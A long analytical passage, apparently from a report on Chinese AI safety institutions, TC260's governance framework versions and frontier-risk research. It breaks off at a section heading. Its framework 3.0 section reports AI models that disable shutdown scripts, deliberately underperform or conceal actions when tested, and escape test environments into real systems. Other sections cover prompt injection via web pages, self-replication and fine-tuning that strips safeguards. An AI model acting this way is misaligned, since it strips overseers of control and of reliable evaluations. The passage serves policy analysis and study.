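Corvino expects this to narrow the choice of research questions. A young researcher at a small American non-profit can spend years on an idea that neither the government nor any leading company considers important. State institutions are more hierarchical and put more weight on credentials, so he thinks new ideas are harder to pursue there until officials take an interest.

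The evidence on research questions is weaker than the evidence on careers. In March 2025, for example, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu published a method for supervising AI systems that surpass humans, according to AI Safety in China. This is not a typical government concern. State employment seems more likely to discourage work that criticises policy, such as an independent audit of how well the internet regulator enforces its rules.

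### CnAISDA

Chinese experts built the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) within these limits. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to voice concern about AI in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese figures then took part in the 2023 Bletchley summit and signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which made the subject more respectable in China.

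After Britain and the United States founded their safety institutes, these experts wanted a Chinese body that could talk to those institutes. The lack of one had helped keep China out of important technical discussions, according to the Stanford University DigiChina analysis *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* CnAISDA's founders announced it in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit.

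It has eight founding members:

- **Universities and research institutes:** Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation.
- **State-backed laboratories:** the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- **Government-affiliated think tanks:** CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

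CnAISDA's best-known figures are the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. All three had government and international connections before it was founded. Its Chinese name translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". That name puts development before safety, and "network" describes the structure more accurately than "association" does.

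Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and also advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to have been set up to test frontier models itself. Corvino adds that it began without its own budget or staff, as a network of people already employed by Tsinghua, CAICT and other members. Other institutions therefore probably pay the 10 people attributed to it in the 2025 headcount.

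CnAISDA's relationship with the government is also unclear. Its leaders say they have official support, which Singer and colleagues find credible, but no government representative publicly endorsed CnAISDA in the weeks after its launch.

CnAISDA has since become more active abroad, but there is less sign of change at home. It met foreign counterparts at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in summer 2025. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary published by AI Frontiers later that year, still described obstacles to its influence. Tsinghua I-AIIG, the university's institute for international AI governance, reports that a conference workshop drew more than 70 participants, including delegates from Britain, the United States and India. It says CnAISDA will continue research on testing frontier models and promote safety standards. This research plan is still far from a testing programme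 with its own engineers and access to unreleased models.

CnAISDA is only partly an example of the shortage Corvino describes. Its founders may have lacked money for a laboratory, but the Chinese state could have paid for a testing institute if it had wanted one. Singer and colleagues give political reasons for setting up CnAISDA as a network. This spared the government from choosing one institution over its rivals, and let China join international discussions without imposing binding safety rules on its own developers.

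### Companies that sell safety testing

Chinese companies pay for some safety work because the law requires it. Any company that launches a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. ChinaTalk puts the number at more than 6,000 filings. Each applicant needs a safety report of over 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. It must also show that its model handles sensitive questions acceptably without refusing too many ordinary ones.

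A writer for ChinaTalk posed as a student start-up and asked sellers on Taobao, China's largest shopping site, for help registering an AI model. The sellers quoted between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan, or about $2,000 to $11,000. One promised to finish the paperwork in 15 working days, expected the review to take about four months, and offered a full refund if the regulator refused the application. Some local governments pay subsidies to companies with registered models, so a successful applicant may recover the fee.

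More specialised companies offer technical tests. RealAI attacks its customers' models to find weaknesses, filters their output and monitors them after launch. It also publishes research and works on loss-of-control scenarios. *China’s RealAI Launches World’s First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool* (Sun, 2024) describes another of its products, which warns users of faked faces in live video. Another company, BotSmart, sells tests of a model's "ideological alignment". The developer Zhipu AI says the internet company NetEase tests Zhipu's models for dangerous capabilities before release.

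BotSmart claims that the Chinese AI safety market exceeded 89 billion yuan in 2024 and could reach 242 billion in 2028, growing by 22.3% a year, but those totals imply growth of about 28% a year. The 2024 figure is more than half of all Chinese charitable donations in 2023, so it probably includes a lot of ordinary cybersecurity, since *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". ChinaTalk also doubts the forecast, partly because companies that build on an already approved open-weight model have less to prove to regulators.

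These companies are a poor substitute for philanthropy because customers mostly buy what the regulator checks, which has mainly been political and social content. China has no legal requirement to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. Leading Chinese models have done badly on tests of such risks, and officials have reacted little. Demand could change if regulators hold companies liable for what AI agents do, since a list of blocked words is of little use against an agent that makes payments or runs other software.

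Concordia AI is between a charity and a business. SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a profile of its founder on a Singapore conference's website, calls it a social enterprise.

### Is money the main constraint?

Corvino's claim is most convincing for researchers. The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. Similarly, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium says in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that the Chinese government takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem.

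How the state ranks risks affects what it pays for. In a report summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT acknowledged that very advanced AI could escape human control, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term. The government's main work report for 2025 discussed large AI models but not their safety. Singer and colleagues concluded that economic growth was Chinese leaders' immediate priority, and that the leaders backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a role in international discussions.

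The state does have money for AI. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion state-led fund for AI start-ups, at least 13 times Corvino's highest estimate for a year of Western safety philanthropy. Such a fund is spent over several years and is meant to earn a return, so officials could not simply transfer it to safety research. Still, a government with these resources could easily pay for a national testing institute. It has not done so mainly because of its priorities rather than a shortage of private donors.

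Political limits also contribute to the shortage. The Overseas NGO Law restricts foreign donors, however much they have to spend, and the Charity Law was meant to keep private organisations from setting a political agenda. Officials tightly control technical standards as well. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists the five leaders of TC260's working group on AI safety. All of them come from state or state-backed bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

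Chinese safety research has nevertheless grown without large private donors. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025. Of the 28 main research groups it identified, 20 were at universities. Two months are weak evidence of a trend, and paper counts do not show how many people have permanent jobs. Companies have expanded their safety work too. The signatories of the December 2024 pledge also promised to fund dedicated safety teams, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a new safety department at ByteDance in October 2026.

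This growth fits a narrower version of Corvino's argument. Professors can write safety papers on a university salary, but an independent organisation needs a funder. Most conference papers on safety do not credit Open Philanthropy with funding, so a country without such a funder should lack safety organisations much more than safety papers. China seems to fit this pattern, though the 2025 headcount overstates the difference.

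Corvino is probably right that a lack of money limits the number of independent safety organisations in China more directly than a lack of concerned researchers does. The claim is weaker if it extends to the government, which has the money and has chosen to spend it on other things. If a Chinese billionaire offered to endow an independent institute, officials' willingness to let it register and choose its own research would show whether the main obstacle was money or politics.

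## China's AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the main public record of how Chinese officials and their technical advisers see the dangers of AI. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has published a version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Companies are not legally required to follow it. The framework lists risks and proposes countermeasures, and TC260 uses it to plan technical standards.

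### Version 1.0, September 2024

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. The framework was meant to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's diplomatic proposal on AI, and to build consensus among governments, companies, research institutes and individuals. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and English versions of the title differ. TC260's own translation uses "safety", as does the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). Another law firm, Haynes Boone, used "security" in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*.

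Version 1.0 divided risks into two groups. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as biased training data or a model whose decisions nobody can explain. Application risks come from its use, and include deepfakes and access to knowledge about nuclear or biochemical weapons. The measures were general, with separate advice for developers, service providers and users. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares this version to a declaration of principles.

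Accounts differ on whether version 1.0 had a third group of risks, covering effects on society. Geopolitechs says it did, and gives job losses and the electricity use of data centres as examples. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the group was added in 2025. The disagreement is mostly about headings. Sheehan and Singer quote a vague line in version 1.0 about changing views of employment, but version 2.0 gave such effects their own category.

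In January 2025, four months after the release, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to put the framework's advice into practice. By October 2025, some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect.

### Version 2.0 and its five risk levels

CNCERT, China's emergency response centre for cyberattacks, organised the drafting of version 2.0, which appeared on 15 September 2025. Its acknowledgements list Alibaba, Huawei, universities and leading research laboratories. This version added the third category, derivative risks, which covers the effects of widespread AI use on jobs, energy, education and ethics.

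It was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models, according to Sheehan and Singer. A flaw in a base model can spread to every product that developers build on it, and criminals can train "malicious models" more easily if they start from a free one. The document's only proposed remedy was to assess the spread of such flaws more thoroughly, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

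The AI Safety Governance Framework warns that terrorists could gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it composes an answer. It tells developers to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data. This countermeasure leaves a gap, because a model that can search outside documents may find what its developer excluded from training.

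The most practical addition was a scale for grading risks. Version 1.0 had only suggested grading AI systems. The new scale has five levels (low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious), and the grade depends on how intelligent the system is and on where and how widely people use it.

A model that suggests recipes to a few thousand people would score low on all three factors. An agent that balances the load on a provincial power grid would belong near the top of the scale, because it works in critical infrastructure, acts on its own and affects millions of people. If a regulator had adopted the scale, the grid agent's developer would have to justify much stronger safeguards.

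The scheme was not yet close to being adopted. Sheehan and Singer describe it as fairly high-level, and its drafters expected each industry's regulators to adapt it. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading. According to Concordia AI, grading was still among TC260's drafting priorities in April 2026.

Version 2.0 also reorganised its advice by stage of an AI system's life, with more than 30 measures for development, deployment, operation and use. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and companies that deploy models should check outside tools for vulnerabilities.

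### Version 3.0 and models that deceive their testers

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The official notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released"), published by Xinhuanet (新华网) in 2026, lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre among the drafters. A Korean opinion article in OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* ("China's Chilling AI Risk Warning, What Do We"), gives the number of drafting bodies as 26.

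TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI has moved from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks". It keeps the three categories of risk but gives AI agents and embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) separate headings under application risks. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law, explained the change in a state television interview that the local news site 杭州网 republished as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!"). He said that earlier technology mostly copied events from the physical world into computers, whereas an agent's actions inside a computer now have consequences outside it.

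In early 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China, and Concordia AI describes a series of official warnings that followed. In March, for example, CNCERT warned that instructions hidden in a web page could cause OpenClaw to leak data.

Version 3.0 covers deceptive models under the heading "behaviour deviates from expectations". TC260 warns that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, get around safeguards, and take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real capabilities or refuse a user's instructions.

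A boxed passage cites industry reports of such behaviour. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script so they could keep working after a user told them to stop. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Models trying to raise their test scores exploited flaws in the test environment, broke out of it and entered real systems elsewhere.

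The passage names no company, but the last example closely resembles the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. If the drafters had that case in mind, they treated an American failure as evidence about AI models in general. They list such behaviour among the inherent risks, so they regard it as a weakness of the technology that can appear without an attacker or a careless user.

TC260 concludes that these behaviours make AI systems harder to control and interrupt, and safety evaluations less reliable. Unreliable evaluations are a problem for the framework because it depends heavily on them. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On"), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told the state media outlet 央广网 that companies are meant to assess themselves, third parties to verify the results, and regulators to carry out spot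 checks, while testers keep changing the content of the tests. Independent checks can expose a company that conceals bad results, but they are less effective when a model can detect that it is being tested.

In the same article, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre acknowledged that China still lacked routine specialist tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. His centre helped write the framework, so his criticism is good evidence that current practice falls short of it.

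The measures for agents are more specific. OhmyNews reports that an appendix would require each agent to have its own identity, only the permissions it needs, and human approval for high-risk operations. A company retiring an agent should withdraw its credentials and shut down any processes still running. The article compares these measures to managing an employee from hiring to departure.

Other entries are about geopolitics. TC260 lists, among the inherent risks of computing infrastructure, "individual countries" using export controls and technological monopolies to cut off chips, software and services. This is national framing in the sense used earlier, because it defines a risk by the country that causes it. A reader who rejects this entry as a complaint about American policy can still accept the entry on deceptive models, which rests on separate evidence.

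### Loss of control in the three versions

Tsinghua University's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no agreed definition of loss of control in the Chinese literature on AI.

Version 1.0 of the framework presented loss of control as a remote possibility. Geopolitechs summarises it as an extreme scenario in which AI becomes self-aware and escapes human control. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, citing Reuters, reports that the framework includes the risk of advanced AI obtaining resources, replicating itself and seeking power.

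Version 2.0 put more emphasis on prevention. A new appendix on trustworthy AI began with human control and asked that people keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, the framework proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" so that operators could stop a system quickly. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates.

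By version 3.0, preventing loss of control was part of one of the five governing principles. The preface also says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether the pace and direction of change will exceed human control. The reports of disabled shutdown scripts are a problem for version 2.0's remedy, one-click control, which is of little use if the model can disable the switch.

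Loss of control thus went from a speculative scenario in 2024 to a risk with reported incidents in 2026. That does not make it the government's main concern, since the chapter of version 3.0 that calls for keeping AI under human control also describes innovation and development as the "first priority".

Other official bodies have treated the risk as less pressing. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, acknowledged the risk in its 2025 safety report but gave it only medium-to-low priority. TC260 answers to a different regulator, the CAC. The two positions are compatible if TC260 is listing what could go wrong and CAICT is deciding what to deal with first. CAICT's assessment also predates the incidents of summer 2026, so its view may have changed.

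In 2025, CAICT published results only on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. In February 2026, it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its AI Safety Benchmark, the set of tests it uses on models. Concordia AI notes that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the benchmark's risks.

### What Chinese law requires

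Wen describes the framework as a voluntary yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. A company that follows it may also win more trust from customers. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster.

China's binding rules on AI mostly concern services and their effects on users.

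| Subject of the rules | In force since | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Providers whose services can influence public opinion must undergo a safety assessment and file with the CAC |
| Labelling | September 2025 | Providers must mark AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's data |
| AI companions | July 2026 | Platforms whose chatbots have more than 100,000 monthly users must submit a safety assessment |

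Because they are binding, the companion rules have had much more force. *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all withdrew the feature that let users create their own chatbots before the rules took effect on 15 July. ByteDance's platform alone had hosted more than 8 million of these chatbots by May 2024. The Shanghai branch of the CAC shut down another 14,000 chatbots.

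Many of the companion rules protect users, for example by banning virtual partners designed to create dependency and chatbots that romanticise suicide. The rules also forbid content that "endangers national security". Alex Colville, who writes the newsletter, thinks the rules make chatbots safer in some ways but also give platforms more power over what chatbots say to users. According to Sheehan and Singer, China has written its binding AI rules mainly to control political content, and privacy, discrimination and jobs have been secondary concerns.

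China's generative AI rules do little about loss of control before release, because they exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore run a hacking test like OpenAI's on an unreleased model without filing anything under those rules. Hacking laws would still apply, but only after the model had attacked someone else's computers.

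Regulators have begun to address agents directly. In May 2026 the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Outlook India reports that the policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China has started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI believes would be the first in the world. On 1 September, two weeks before version 3.0 appeared, the CAC official Wang Lihong called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

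China has no general AI law, though one could go further. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have outlined a new version of their model law that would require developers to monitor and prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control. A group at the China University of Political Science and Law, where Wen works, wants rules on accountability for extreme risks. Concordia AI says it is unclear whether the state will pass a comprehensive law.

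### Where Chinese and American documents overlap

Much of the framework resembles American approaches to AI governance. *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries in their original languages and found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems. Documents from both countries also supported involving many kinds of organisation in governance and using AI to improve safety.

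These shared concerns appear in version 3.0, where TC260 lists poor explainability, bias and a lack of robustness as the three risks of algorithms. They are practical subjects for talks because engineers in both countries can measure them, at least in part, without first agreeing about politics. But the overlap is weak evidence of shared priorities, since two governments can both list unreliable systems as a risk and still spend their money on different things. Guo and Zhang compared what appears next to "safety" in the two countries' policy texts and found differences that a list of common topics would not show.

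The Chinese list is also much longer. According to OhmyNews, it includes all the catastrophic risks that worry American legislators, and adds ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and threats to cultural diversity. OhmyNews infers that American officials mainly fear technology that escapes human control, while Chinese officials mainly fear technology that disrupts state and social order. This overstates the difference, because version 3.0 devotes considerable space to models that disobey. American and Chinese negotiators could discuss escaped agents productively, but they would probably make no progress on export controls, because TC260 considers them a safety risk and Washington considers them a safeguard.

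### Whether the concern is real

A government might publish a safety framework because it is worried, because it wants influence abroad, or both. To judge which, Sheehan and Singer asked who version 2.0 was written for. TC260 released an official English translation and tied version 1.0 to a diplomatic initiative, which suggests a foreign audience. But it launched version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, even though the United Nations General Assembly met the following week, and version 1.0 had led to Chinese standards. They concluded that the framework was mainly for Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers, and so probably reflected what its drafters thought.

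Version 3.0 fits that reading less well. TC260 again released it in two languages during Cybersecurity Week. But ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, cited it the next day when asked about warnings from American AI researchers, and called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". The timing was useful to China because President Xi Jinping was expected in Washington later that month. However, TC260 has published every version in the same part of September, so it probably did not choose the date for the visit.

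Colville's objection to the 2025 generative AI standard, which lists political violations first, is more about priorities than sincerity. Sheehan and Singer largely agree with him about the binding rules, and they also write that China gives development more weight than risk in both its statements and its actions. They disagree with him about how much the newer material on weapons and loss of control matters while companies are still free to ignore it.

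The drafters' concern is probably real, since public relations would hardly require a passage on disabled shutdown scripts or an official telling state media which tests are missing. It is harder to judge from a technical document how far the leadership shares that concern. The mandatory standard for agents will be better evidence of the leadership's views, particularly if it applies to models before release and regulators enforce it when a large Chinese company objects.

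### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's proposal for an international AI body has prompted the same argument about motives. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. That September, Geopolitechs predicted that the organization would replace CnAISDA, the network of Chinese safety institutions, as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. In late 2025 a commentary in the journal *Nature* urged other countries to join, and the China Media Project published a reply.

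A government's decision on whether to join depends largely on what the organisation is for. Membership could give it a voice in common safety rules, including rules for Chinese models that its citizens already use. It could also make the country a market for Chinese products and lend support to Chinese positions elsewhere. A government could fully accept TC260's analysis of deceptive models and still decline to join because of these commercial and diplomatic effects.

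Foreign minister Wang Yi presided over the organisation's launch on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened in Shanghai. The weekly industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026), from a Chinese engineering centre for industrial security, reports a signing ceremony for the founding agreement and says the organisation is based in Shanghai. In version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 describes the organisation as an authoritative and open platform for international cooperation on AI safety.

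Xi's announcements at the conference were mostly about access to AI. He promised developing countries 5,000 training opportunities and proposed AI application centres with the African Union, the Arab League and CELAC, a group of Latin American and Caribbean states. Colville describes an existing centre of this kind in Malaysia as a showcase for Chinese products and standards, and a base for private lobbying. But the CAC also published a proposal at the conference for international cooperation on trustworthy agents, covering safety governance over an agent's whole life cycle.

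The organisation's role in safety also depends on its relationship with the United Nations. Guo said in September that China wanted the UN to play the main role in global AI governance. The United States had already called the UN's scientific panel on AI "a significant overreach", so a Chinese-led body is unlikely to bring the two largest AI powers under common rules soon.

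## Frontier-risk research in China

TC260 warns in its framework about models that deceive their testers or break out of test environments, but other organizations run the experiments behind such warnings. Researchers at Chinese universities and Shanghai AI Laboratory study many of the same questions as Western safety researchers and often build on their work. They have also made one of the field's more alarming claims, that ordinary open-weight models could already copy themselves in 2024.

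### Concordia AI's paper database

Concordia AI has collected Chinese papers on frontier safety since 2023. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) explains that a paper or preprint qualifies if Chinese authors contributed substantially to it and it studies frontier models, mainly large general-purpose models and models for scientific research. A paper on making a small image classifier more robust would count toward the Emerging Technology Observatory's broad total but would not qualify for Concordia AI's collection. Concordia AI accepts leaving out many relevant papers to keep the collection clearly defined.

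| Period | Chinese frontier-safety papers per month |
|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | nearly 15 |
| May 2024 to November 2025 | about 30 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

The figure of 30 is an estimate, while the other figures are Concordia AI's own counts. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the database held more than 700 papers by November 2025, and the earlier rates account for only about 130 of them. Monthly output therefore roughly quadrupled in the two years to spring 2026.

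Concordia AI released the latest edition of its annual report on 14 July 2026, with a website for exploring the database. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, uses the database in *Nathan Goes to China* to put Chinese output at 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026. He calls this a more than tenfold rise from "a couple" a month in 2023, but Concordia AI's figure for most of 2023 is six a month, which makes the rise eight- to tenfold.

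Labenz guesses that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries publish between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month. China's output would match theirs at the low end of that range and be several times smaller at the high end. The range is too wide to rank the countries, but the comparison counts against the idea that China does almost no frontier safety research.

Concordia AI also uses the database to identify research groups. It lists a group if one of its researchers is among the last two or three authors on at least three papers, because in this field those authors usually supervised the work. In spring 2024 it listed 11 groups, mostly at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. One of them was a team at ByteDance whose safety researchers worked in the United States. By 2026 Concordia AI listed 28 groups.

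### Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing groups

Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for about one in ten papers in the database, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. If that share has held since 2023, the laboratory had contributed to about 70 papers by late 2025. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards, so the laboratory's research has an unusually direct route into official guidance.

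Zhou set out the laboratory's guiding idea at the World AI Conference in 2024: each gain in a model's capability should come with an equal gain in safety. On a graph of capability against safety, the model would move along a 45-degree line, after which the laboratory named its safety programme, AI45. The idea is hard to apply because nobody has a common unit for capability and safety, and the slope of the line depends on how each axis is scaled. Labenz found that Chinese researchers largely accept that Chinese models are currently below the line.

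AI45 covers interpretability, robot safety and the safety of AI in science, among other subjects. The laboratory also runs OpenCompass, a testing system with hundreds of benchmarks for Chinese and foreign models, and in 2026 it released a safety platform called Shu'an. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo calls the laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator of frontier models in China. Because it trains large models itself, its staff know how training choices change a model's behaviour and can study a model's internals as well as its answers.

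The laboratory's independence is limited. Triolo points out that it builds models, receives government support and has commercial interests, while also testing models that compete with its own. He found little public evidence that it can demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its results affect whether a regulator approves a model.

Triolo sees a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the testing infrastructure, while groups in Beijing work more on which risks to test for and how governments should respond. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Zeng Yi's group in Beijing, covers catastrophic and existential risks. It lists 21 authors, 20 of whom give the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance as an affiliation. The September 2025 headcount listed that institute under policy, with a staff of 5. Many of the 20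 may be students or hold their main post elsewhere, since most also list the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Even so, the paper shows that the headcount badly understated the group's technical work.

Tsinghua University opened an AI safety hub in Beijing in July 2026. Labenz, who attended the launch, heard speakers name Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as their models. The researchers who presented that day cited earlier work by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Labenz found no English-language coverage of the event.

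### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It is separate from TC260's similarly named framework and has more in common with the safety policies of Western AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies with such policies and describes their usual contents: how the company finds and measures risks, the thresholds it sets, the safeguards it adds, when it would pause, and who decides.

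A companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applied the framework to models from China and abroad. It covered seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that proceeds without human control
- strategic deception, in which a model misleads people to reach a goal
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

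For each risk, the analysis covers the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that would make the harm possible. The framework then sets two thresholds, a yellow line for early warning and a red line for risks that the developer should not tolerate.

| Zone | Position of the model | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring |
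| Yellow | Between the two lines | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment |
| Red | Beyond the red line | Suspend deployment, development or both |

Suppose a developer wants to sell an agent that manages companies' cloud servers, and assesses the risk that it will self-replicate. The environment is risky because the agent will hold passwords and have access to powerful machines. The threat could come from the agent itself, if it tries to avoid replacement, or from a criminal instructing it. The relevant capability is starting a working copy of itself on another machine.

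If the agent fails every step of such a test, it belongs in the green zone. If it can complete most steps in a laboratory, the developer should treat that as a warning, perhaps by removing its permission to create new servers and selling it only to a few customers under close monitoring. If it could copy itself despite realistic safeguards and people could not reliably stop the copies, the developer should halt the release and possibly further training.

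No model crossed a red line in the 2025 tests, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. For self-replication and deception, most models were in the green zone and some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests, where the testers could not rule out that most models had passed the yellow line. The AI research newsletter Import AI judged the findings similar to those of Western laboratories.

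The next edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), updated the methods in five areas. For cyberattacks, it added 17 harder scenarios to the laboratory's benchmark, because a test that every model fails cannot show how close a model is to the yellow line. It also introduced an exercise in which one side looks for weaknesses and the other repairs them automatically.

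The framework depends on the developer's willingness to obey it. AI Frontiers credits the tests with building on the best practice worldwide, but nobody outside the company can enforce a suspension. A laboratory that has spent a year training a model has an incentive to decide that the model is still in the yellow zone. Western policies have the same weakness when the company judges its own results.

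Open-weight models are harder to control than hosted ones because a developer can switch off a service it hosts but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Labenz thinks Chinese officials worry less about this because they could press cloud providers inside China to remove a dangerous model. Governments elsewhere mostly lack that power, so a model that China could contain within its borders would remain available in other countries.

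In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, published a version of the risk management framework for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Z.AI. This goes a step beyond a framework from a state-backed laboratory, because a commercial developer that releases its own weights helped write the rules for doing so. The better test of the framework will be whether Z.AI ever delays or limits a release because of it.

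### Why fine-tuning weakens safety training

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, or train it further, which can remove its safeguards. Earlier papers had shown how easily this happens. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), from Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, tried to explain why. It won a best-paper award in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

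The explanation uses data compression. A program that predicts the next word well can store a text in fewer bits, because it only needs to record where its predictions were wrong. The better a model has learned a set of texts, the further it can compress them. A language model learns first from a huge collection of general text (pre-training) and then from a far smaller set of examples of good behaviour (alignment).

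The Peking University group derived how a model's grasp of its pre-training text and its alignment examples changes when someone adds a little new training data that conflicts with the alignment examples. They found that the effect on each set of data is roughly inversely proportional to its size. If the pre-training text is a thousand times larger than the alignment set, fine-tuning changes the model's grasp of the alignment examples about a thousand times faster than its grasp of the pre-training text. They compare this to springs, and call the model's tendency to return to its earlier behaviour "elasticity".

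To test this, they first trained models towards a desired behaviour, such as safe answers, and then fine-tuned them on examples of the opposite. Performance fell quickly at first. Once a model was close to its behaviour before alignment, the decline slowed sharply, as the theory predicts. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training data.

That last finding is the most worrying, since developers keep increasing both. But the theory simplifies how models learn, and the experiments used models far smaller than today's largest systems, so the trend may not continue at that scale. Elasticity describes how quickly training on a small data set loses its effect, and does not mean that a model wants to resist its developers.

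Other Chinese groups have looked for defences. According to AI Safety in China, researchers at South China University of Technology trained a model to answer dangerous questions with harmless but irrelevant text, such as instructions for making coffee in reply to a question about a bomb. An attacker who fine-tunes this model to cooperate also damages its general ability to follow instructions, which makes it much less useful. A team from Peking University and Tsinghua instead tried to erase hazardous knowledge from a model's internal representations so that retraining could not restore it. Both teams reported better results than earlier methods on benchmarks they chose themselves.

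This research matters particularly in China, where leading developers release their models' weights. A safeguard that works only on the developer's own servers gives little protection once anyone can download the model.

### Fudan University's self-replication tests

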